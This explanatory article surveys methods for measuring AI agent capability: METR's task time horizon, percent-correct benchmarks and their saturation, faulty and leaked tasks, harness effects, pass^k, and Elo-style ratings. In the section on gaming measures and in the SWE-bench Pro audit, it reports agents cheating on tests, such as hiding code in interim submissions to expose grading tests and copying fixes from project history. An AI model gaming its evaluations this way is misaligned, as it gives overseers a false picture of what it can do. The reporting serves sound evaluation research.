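# Measuring AI agent capability: the task time horizon and its alternatives

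## What a summary measure does, and how the time horizon works

The *task time horizon* measures an AI agent's capability in units of human working time. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, provided the task is the kind of work researchers tested it on. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from the research non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Other groups summarize capability by the percentage of tasks an agent solves, ratings from head-to-head contests, indices that combine many tests, money earned, professionals' judgments, or the number of steps an agent can take.

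### Agents, harnesses and benchmarks

An *agent* is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. A language model alone only produces text. The software around it, called the *harness* or scaffold, passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the output and repeats the cycle until the model submits an answer or reaches a usage limit. Kwa and colleagues ran most of their agents in a simple harness, Modular, in which the model wrote one command at a time. For OpenAI's o1 they used a more complex one, Triframe, in which the model proposed six possible actions and scored each one twice before the harness executed the best.

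A score therefore describes a model and its harness together. When METR switched evaluation software, the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes on the same tasks, while that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Both changes are well within the margins of error, though GPT-4o's scores on individual tasks differed by more than chance would explain.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring attempts. METR's original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, which takes a person three seconds, is to identify which of four file names is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to repair the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. In every case, code scores the attempt.

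The percentage of tasks solved is hard to use for comparing models released years apart. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored 100% on METR's one-step tasks, and GPT-3 scored zero on the longer ones, so neither group of tasks could rank all the models released since 2019. A measure that covers the whole range can also be plotted against release dates. Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizons of leading models had doubled about every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025. METR later estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, using an enlarged suite of 228 tasks. Such trends can be extrapolated, but they may not continue.

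A summary measure also has practical uses. Many developers have committed to choosing safeguards according to what their models can do, and they need a scale on which to set thresholds. Planning for automation also requires a scale. Kwa and colleagues, for example, used a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, as their milestone, partly because new employees begin to produce value after roughly that long.

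### The logistic curve and the logit

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1. The *logit* is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which here is ln 4, or about 1.39. The *logistic curve* runs the other way and turns a logit x back into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Suppose that an agent's ability and a task's difficulty are both numbers on one scale, and that the logit of success is the first minus the second. Then the curve gives these chances:

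| Ability minus difficulty (logits) | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

If the agent improves by one logit, its success rate rises by 23 percentage points on a task it used to complete half the time, but by only about three points on a task it used to complete 95% of the time. The same gain in ability can thus produce very different changes in percentages, which is the main reason statisticians prefer to work in logits.

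### From human hours to a horizon

METR first pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks in the same environment as the agents, with bonuses for success and speed. The *human time* of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because completion times spread out roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and because it predicted the agents' results better.

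The calculation of human time excludes people's failed attempts. Many people failed for reasons that have little to do with the task, such as boredom or a payment scheme that rewarded giving up early, but excluding failed attempts probably makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are. Researchers estimated the time for 21 tasks that had no usable human time. The seven tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, have a human time of eight hours by definition, and to pass one, an agent must match the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours on it.

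The agent then attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. The last step is to fit a logistic curve to the results, with the logarithm of human time in the place of difficulty:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)$$

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are fitted for each agent to make the observed passes and failures as likely as possible. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β is how much the logit falls each time the task doubles in length. The 80% horizon is the length at which the logit equals 1.39, which is 1.39/β doublings below h.

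Each task in a family of n similar tasks gets a weight of 1/√n, which prevents large families from dominating the fit. Sixteen variants of one puzzle together count as four tasks.

Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so the time horizon is not how long an agent can run unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* limits the measure to tasks like those in the suite, and METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ greatly.

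### A worked example

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two figures determine the whole curve. The 50% horizon, 289 minutes, is 10.7 times as long as the 80% horizon, a difference of 3.42 doublings. The logit falls from 1.39 to zero over those doublings, so β is 1.39/3.42, or about 0.41 logits per doubling. A 16-hour task is 1.73 doublings longer than the 50% horizon, which puts its logit at −0.70 and the chance of success at 33%.

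| Human time of task | Distance from 50% horizon | Logit | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 8.17 doublings shorter | 3.31 | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 3.42 doublings shorter | 1.39 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2.27 doublings shorter | 0.92 | 71% |
| 4 h 49 min | none | 0 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 1.73 doublings longer | −0.70 | 33% |

The table's figures, such as the 33%, come from a smooth curve fitted to uneven results. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* noted that the model succeeded on a quarter of the tasks between two and four hours long, but on about half of those between four and sixteen hours. Most tasks in the shorter range were in cybersecurity, where this model did badly.

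The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and an agent seldom has a 50% chance on each one. GPT-5, for instance, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first measured it. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

Time horizon estimates have wide margins of error. METR gave Opus 4.5 a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Thomas Kwa wrote in a note on the method's limits that he could not tell whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. On the enlarged task suite, the estimate changed to 5 hours 20 minutes, and the interval still ran from under three hours to about twelve.

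The choice of success rate can also reverse a ranking. On the original suite, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 173 minutes, shorter than Opus 4.5's, but an 80% horizon of 32 minutes, slightly longer than Opus 4.5's. Those two horizons imply a slope of 0.57 logits per doubling of task length. The two models' fitted curves cross at a task length of about 49 minutes, so GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has the better predicted chance of success on shorter tasks and Opus 4.5 on longer ones.

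The 50% and 80% horizons come from the same two fitted numbers, so they are not separate measurements, and a few failures on trivial tasks can change the slope of the entire curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) demonstrates this with Claude Opus 4.6, a later model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, by changing every failure on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. The 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Without those failures, the fitted curve was steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon but nearly doubled the 80% horizon. In the same note, a version that gave all models one common slope best predicted results on unseen task families, which suggests that the separate slopes pick up a good deal of noise.

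### Three ways to anchor difficulty

Other summary measures use the same curve to convert the gap between two numbers into a probability. They differ in where the second number comes from.

In an *Elo rating* system, familiar from chess, the curve uses the difference between two agents' ratings to predict each agent's expected share of wins. Adding 100 points to every rating changes none of the predictions, so a rating only shows how an agent compares with the other competitors.

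*Item response theory*, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, scores each model against questions instead of against rival models. It estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. A question is rated as hard if only strong test-takers answer it correctly, and test-takers are rated as strong if they answer hard questions correctly. In the best-known AI example, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The method doesn't require timing humans, but one model's score can change when other models' results are added, and the units have no meaning of their own.

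The time horizon method defines a task's difficulty as the logarithm of the time it takes a human, so difficulty is fixed before any agent attempts the task. Kwa and colleagues could therefore fit each agent separately and report the result in minutes and hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) see this link to an outside scale as the method's key idea. They also tested the method's assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI, by a constant amount for each doubling of human time.

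On METR's software tasks, the assumption holds fairly well overall. Across the original suite, human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in average success rates. But when Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated the difficulty of 228 tasks from the results of 26 models, they found that it barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though METR's chart shows both as tenfold increases.

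Nguyen and Fithian used item response theory to estimate the models' abilities, then rescaled the estimates to METR's scale. The rescaled abilities matched METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), more closely than the horizons from their improved fit did. They point out that nothing guaranteed this match, but it suggests that METR's figures work well as a scale of ability even in the range where converting them into human minutes is unreliable.

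### Questions to ask of any measure

What an hour means on the time horizon scale depends on whose working time is measured. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some problems from METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers' times, so an hour on this scale is closer to an hour of work by a competent newcomer than by an experienced employee.

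A benchmark cannot reliably measure the capability of an agent that solves nearly all of its tasks or nearly none. The longest of METR's 228 tasks is 30 hours, and METR considers time horizons above 16 hours on that suite unreliable. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR tried to raise this limit in November 2026 by adding far longer tasks.

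The effort needed to extend the range also matters, because agents keep improving. The original suite drew on more than 800 human attempts and 2,529 hours of work. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in the enlarged suite that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. Measuring a horizon at higher reliability also takes more work. Kwa estimates that a 99% horizon would require around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of length, with far fewer than one in a hundred of them faulty. If two in a hundred were faulty, no agent could reach 99%, and every 99% horizon would be zero.

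When people care about a measure, they have a reason to game it. The LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot*, from December 2025, observed that only 14 tasks lay in the range of one to four hours, where that year's leading models were competing, and that the topics of those tasks were public. A developer could train on similar material and raise its model's horizon, perhaps without intending to. Agents also cheat on the tasks themselves. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its interim submissions to expose the tests that would be used to grade it. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

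Establishing what a measure predicts outside the test is the hardest part. Kwa warns that doubling the time horizon does not double the amount of work people can delegate, since a stronger agent may need help half as often but fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix. Some tasks are worth delegating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. Converting a horizon into hours saved requires knowing how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and doing parts of the job themselves, and those figures have to come from watching people work with an agent.

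## Percent-correct scores and why they saturate

A *percent-correct score* is the number of tasks an agent solves divided by the number it attempts. SWE-bench Verified, long the most widely used test of coding agents, is scored this way. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a bug report or request that users filed with one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the report and the code as it stood before the human fix, and edits the code. It gets one point if hidden tests show that the problem is gone and nothing else has broken, and zero otherwise.

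Percent-correct scores take little work to produce, because a program does the grading and nobody has to time human experts or find rival agents. They are easy to understand, and anyone who has the tasks and tests can repeat the measurement.

Running the same benchmark twice seldom gives exactly the same score. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks from three models in two harnesses, with ten complete runs of each configuration. The highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Turning off the deliberate randomness in how a model picks its words did not remove the variation, because rounding and the way a server groups requests also change the output. A lead of two or three points in a single run may therefore be luck.

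### Why the score flattens at both ends

If all the tasks in a benchmark are equally difficult, the logistic curve gives the expected score at each level of ability. Each row of the table represents an agent two logits stronger than the one above. The last two columns assume that some tasks are faulty and no agent can pass them.

| Ability minus difficulty (logits) | All tasks sound | 10% of tasks faulty | 30% of tasks faulty |
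|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| −2 | 12% | 11% | 8% |
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 35% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% | 62% |
| 4 | 98% | 88% | 69% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 90% | 70% |

If all the tasks are sound, an improvement of two logits raises the score by 38 points in the middle of the scale but by less than two points near the top. If 30% of the tasks are faulty, the score levels off near 70%, and a reader who doesn't know about the faults could conclude that the agents have stopped improving.

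Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, which stretches the curve, so the score keeps changing over a wider range of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives each benchmark its own slope, which is gentler when the tasks vary more in difficulty. The curve is still flat at both ends. Guessing can also raise the bottom of the curve, to 25% on questions with four options.

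Percentage scores can hide progress near zero, as they did on ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games from the non-profit ARC Prize in which agents must work out the rules and the goal for themselves. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and its GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% in the same standard harness. Anyone looking only at the percentages would have missed the first improvement, which was seven points compared with 55 for the second, but on a log-odds scale both were about three logits. This conversion is rough because ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on how efficiently an agent plays as well as on whether it succeeds.

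### How long benchmarks last

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems, some of which would take a specialist weeks. The best score was about 5% when Epoch released it in July 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, one problem ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

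Astra's score and the earlier scores come from different versions of the problem set. In June 2026, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Two of the remaining 43 are public and do not count, so 97.6% means 40 out of 41. If models could not get credit for the 19 faulty problems, the highest possible score on the old set was about 62%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% meant it had solved roughly 61% of the sound problems. Some of the increase from 38% to 97.6% may therefore come from these changes.

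Other benchmarks have saturated just as fast. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. ARC Prize built ARC-AGI-3 to test exploration and planning, which ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 did not cover. After Astra's result, ARC Prize is already considering what the next generation should measure.

Progress on SWE-bench Verified slowed at a much lower score. The record rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, a gain no larger than the widest gap Bjarnason and colleagues found between runs of one agent. The remaining tasks were either very hard or flawed.

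### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they judged 59.4% of the tasks faulty. The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that requires a detail missing from the task description. For example, one test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features beyond those described. One task's tests cover three bugs, but its description mentions only one.

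Those 82 tasks are 16% of the benchmark, so an agent that could pass none of them would score at most about 84%, only three points above the record. The audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* still gives Epoch's earlier estimate of a 5–10% error rate, but the page is now labeled "Flawed".

Some models do pass tasks of this kind. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of those tasks require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description does not ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the project, Django, had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

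Researchers call it *contamination* when a model has seen a benchmark's tasks or answers in training. To look for more of it, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies, over 15 turns per task, to try to draw out details they could only have memorized. All three reproduced the original fix or specifics of the description for at least some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced the description and the fix, with line numbers. The exercise proves that answers have leaked, but it doesn't measure how much the leaks have raised scores. A leak helps most on the tasks with unfair tests, because memory may be the only way to pass them.

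OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after another audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents able to run the code investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). A separate audit of the whole set, reported in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15–24% of tasks unsolvable.

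Some of these faults help the agent. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests would pass an incomplete fix. Excluding those tasks, about a quarter of the benchmark was unfair to agents. That implies a ceiling near 75%, but the best score was 80.3%. If the engineers were right, the leading model passed some of the unfair tasks by guessing well, remembering the answers or cheating. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' recorded history. Epoch prevents this on SWE-bench Verified by deleting the later history and cutting off the network. Code that passes without cheating can still fall short of professional standards, as METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would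 not be merged into main* (2026) found when project maintainers reviewed the code.

Keeping part of a benchmark secret allows a more direct check for contamination. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the solutions to 28 of the 48 non-public problems in the old Tier 4, while Epoch holds back the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it did not. Leaked answers would have produced the opposite pattern, but with so few problems, the difference could be due to chance.

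### The same model in two harnesses

In September 2026 ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in two harnesses, and the best scores were 62.7% and 99.9%. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six settings of how much the model reasons:

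| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, scores for the six effort settings differ by up to 45 points. In the Provider Adapter harness, they all fall within about three points, and the highest effort setting does not get the highest score. The same tasks can therefore be saturated in one harness and still informative in another.

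OpenAI had found a similar effect in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% after two changes to ARC Prize's harness, which had been discarding the model's private reasoning after every move and dropping the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI argued that a test should use the settings its customers use. The company benefits from that choice, but a score is a poor guide to the product if the harness keeps discarding the model's earlier reasoning and messages. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness on the grounds that a shared, minimal interface makes companies' models comparable. It now publishes both results.

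Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% from the other harness with Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. TNW made the same comparison in its launch coverage, as it acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

Less visible choices affect coding scores too. Epoch rebuilt its SWE-bench Verified harness in February 2026, and scores rose significantly. Companies have also left out different sets of tasks that would not run on their systems. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, and Epoch uses 484.

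### Solving a task once and solving it every time

An agent that sometimes fails each task can also have the same average score as one that always fails the same tasks. The measure *pass^k* (pronounced "pass hat k") distinguishes them by counting a task as solved only if the agent succeeds in all k attempts. *Pass@k* counts a task as solved if the agent succeeds in at least one of k attempts. When k = 1, both are the ordinary percent-correct score.

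Consider one agent that has an 80% chance on every task, and another that always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest:

| | One attempt | pass^3 | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance on every task | 80% | 51% | 17% | over 99.9% |
| Always solves the same 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The agent with an even chance of succeeding at any task is the better choice when someone can easily check the result and try again. For unattended work, the agent that succeeds at the same tasks every time is safer, because its owner can learn which tasks not to give it.

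To estimate pass^k for a task, researchers run the agent n times, count the c successes, and calculate what share of all possible groups of k attempts contains no failure:

$$\text{pass}^k \approx \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With 8 successes in 10 attempts and k = 8, only one of the 45 possible groups of eight attempts consists entirely of successes, which gives 2.2%. *AgentWorld* (2026) presents this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, but an agent with a true success rate of 80% would succeed eight times in a row 17% of the time. The formula gives 20% after nine successes and 100% after ten. Its estimates average out to the correct 17% over many repetitions of the ten attempts, but a single set of ten gives only a very rough estimate for one task.

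Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, stress that pass^k has to be calculated for each task before averaging. Raising the benchmark-wide average to the power k gives a different and often far lower number. For example, the coding model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on average in the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues. If it had the same 63.5% chance on every task, it would have solved only 10% of them in all five attempts. Its pass^5 was actually 49.1%, and its pass@5 was 76.2%. This means that in a set of five attempts, it could be expected to solve about half of the tasks every time, a quarter never, and 27% only sometimes. Even on a single task, multiplying probabilities is valid only if the attempts are independent, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that they often aren't.

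A rising average can also hide declines on individual tasks. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after extra training on simulated business tasks. Its success rate in banking support rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, but it got worse on 28 of the 104 tasks, in some cases no doubt by chance. Across all five business areas, the share of tasks solved at least once in 20 attempts barely changed, so the training seems to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve.

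In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked whether newer models are more consistent in general. They ran 15 models, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks: GAIA, which tests general assistants, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. An earlier study had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so they used only the other 26. For a task with success rate p, they defined consistency as (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds 80% of the time, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

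Consistency stayed low even in the newest models. An overall reliability score improved only slightly in two years, while accuracy rose. Besides consistency, that score covers how well an agent handles rephrased instructions and technical faults, and how well its confidence matches its results. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. This may be partly because an agent that fails a task every time counts as fully consistent. The study used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, so other studies may find a different pattern.

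Repeated attempts do not make up for a small number of tasks. In a simulation of 20 tasks with 20 attempts each, Milletarì and Kundu found a standard error of 2.5 points when they treated the 400 attempts as separate tasks, and 7.3 points when they allowed for having only 20 tasks. More attempts per task would shrink the first figure towards zero but leave much of the second.

### Harder tasks, logits, partial credit and error rates

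Researchers usually respond to saturation by building a harder benchmark. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, collects 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. An agent can spend $300 on each problem, and must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Answers cannot leak if nobody has found them, and grading does not require an answer key. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, a score of 3%. That leaves plenty of room for improvement, but it puts the strongest agents on the flat bottom of the curve, where one more solved problem would raise the score by half. It is also unclear how many of the 68 any agent could solve for $300. Each new benchmark also has its own scale, which researchers then have to link to the old one statistically.

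Requiring repeated success makes existing tasks harder, but it can also leave many agents tied at zero, so the score can't rank them. On *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 (the rate of succeeding in all three attempts) of zero in one category of tasks.

Converting scores to logits straightens the curve, but it cannot make the measurement more precise. On 500 equally difficult tasks with one attempt each, the standard error is 0.09 logits for an agent scoring 50% and 0.32 for one scoring 98%. A perfect score has no finite logit, so analysts have to adjust it. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) moves scores of 0% and 100% inwards by a tenth of a percentage point. Under that rule, Astra's 40 out of 41 on FrontierMath is 3.7 logits, while 41 out of 41 would be 6.9. One more correct answer would add more than three logits, mostly because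 of the choice of adjustment.

Faulty tasks also distort logits. The record score of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified is 1.4 logits if the highest possible score is 100%, but 3.4 if faulty tasks lower that limit to 84%. Contamination caused a related problem when Zhu fitted one capability scale to many benchmarks. Six of the nine linking benchmarks showed signs consistent with leaked answers. Leaving out those six hardly changed the order of the models (a rank correlation of 0.998), but it changed the distances between them enough to alter Zhu's estimates of how fast AI prices were falling. Percent-correct scores may therefore rank models reliably even when they don't reliably measure the gaps between them.

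Partial credit can separate agents that solve the same tasks. ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions an agent uses on each level with the median for people who completed it, so a less efficient solution earns a lower score. People can solve all of the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score only 48%. Partial credit delays saturation but doesn't prevent it. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline and scored 98.6%, so an agent that needed even fewer actions could score barely higher.

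Near the top of a scale, the error rate is often more informative than the success rate. Going from 98% to 99% halves the number of failures someone has to find and repair. But measuring a low error rate, like measuring a 99% time horizon, takes many tasks, and nearly all of them must be sound. Astra's one failure in 41 FrontierMath problems is compatible with a true error rate as high as 13%, at 95% confidence. Even 500 attempts without a failure would only show that the rate is below about 0.6%. Rabanser and colleagues cite a standard for safety-critical equipment that requires the probability of dangerous failure to be below one in 100,000. An agent would need about 300,000 attempts without a dangerous failure to show that it meets this standard.

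## Ratings from head-to-head comparisons

A percent-correct score requires tasks whose answers someone can check. A market report or a slide deck has no single correct version, but a judge can decide which of two is better, and a rating system turns many such decisions into one number per agent. In principle, a rating also has no maximum, because a new agent that usually beats the top-rated one gets a higher rating. If that held in practice, ratings would not saturate as SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath did.

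### The Elo formula and the Bradley–Terry model

Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess player, designed his system to predict results between players who may never have met. With R for a rating, A's expected share of wins against B is:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A draw counts as half a win for each side. The number 400 is a convention that makes a 400-point lead correspond to odds of 10 to 1.

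| Lead in points | Lead in logits | Odds | Expected share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 1.06 to 1 | 51% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.33 to 1 | 57% |
| 100 | 0.58 | 1.78 to 1 | 64% |
| 174 | 1.00 | 2.72 to 1 | 73% |
| 200 | 1.15 | 3.16 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 2.30 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 4.61 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The *Bradley–Terry model*, from 1952, is the statistical form of the same curve. It gives each competitor a strength β, measured in logits:

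$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{\beta_A}}{e^{\beta_A} + e^{\beta_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B)}}$$

Multiplying β by 400/ln 10 converts it to Elo points, so one logit is about 174 points.

The two systems calculate ratings from results differently. Elo's method updates the ratings after every game, by a constant K times the difference between the actual and the expected result. If K is 32 and a player rated 100 points below the opponent wins, that player gains 32 × 0.64, or about 20 points, and the opponent loses 20. This suits chess players, whose strength changes over the years, but the ratings depend on the choice of K and on the order of the games. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports on a study in which Elo rankings of AI models varied greatly with such settings. The Bradley–Terry model has no settings to choose,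 and it uses all the votes at once to find the strengths that make them most likely.

Suppose 100 voters compare model A with model B, and another 100 compare B with C. A beats B 64 times, and B beats C 64 times. These votes put A 100 points above B and 200 above C, which predicts that A would win 76% of its matches against C, even though no one has compared the two. If 100 voters then compare them and A wins only 60 times, no set of ratings fits all three results. The best fit puts A 57 points above B and B 57 points above C. It predicts 58 wins for A over B, 58 for B over C, and 66 for A over C. These predictions match each model's total number of wins but miss the result of each pairing by about six wins.

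Only the gaps between ratings matter, so the publisher has to fix one point on the scale. A reader who doesn't know that reference point can't interpret a rating of 1,500.

Small differences in rating take many votes to measure. After 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a 95% margin of error of about ±22 points. Reducing the margin to ±10 points takes about 4,600 votes.

### Crowd votes at LMArena

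The best-known ratings of AI models come from Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023, was later renamed LMArena, and is now called Arena. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The operators first calculated ratings with Elo updates, then switched to fitting a Bradley–Terry model. The classic leaderboard ranks models on chat answers rather than long agent tasks, but researchers have examined its ratings unusually closely because it is so prominent.

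Voters tend to prefer long answers and answers with headings, lists and bold type. The operators correct for this by adding style to the model:

$$\text{logit } P(A \text{ beats } B) = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma\,(z_A - z_B)$$

Here z measures a feature such as length, and γ is the advantage per unit of that feature. The fit estimates γ together with the models' strengths. If γ were 0.25, an answer one unit longer would win 56% of the votes between equally strong models, and without the correction the model with longer answers would be rated 43 points higher. The correction works only for features that someone has thought to measure, so it can miss flattery, for example. It can also overcorrect, because some long answers win votes by containing more useful information.

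A larger dispute began in April 2025, when *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the leaderboard favored a few big companies. The paper examined two million comparisons involving 243 models. It discloses that several of its authors worked at Cohere, which had its own models in the ranking.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that Meta had 27 unreleased variants on Chatbot Arena between January and March 2025, Google had 10, and academic labs had none. A company could see how each variant scored and publish only the best result. Because every rating contains some luck, the highest of many ratings is too high on average, even if all the variants are identical. To show this, the researchers submitted two copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the site's operators that they were the same. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models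 ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped. They did, and a gap of 17 points is unremarkable when each margin is about 20 points. But the critics' argument requires only that scores vary by chance and that the company is allowed to choose which one to publish.

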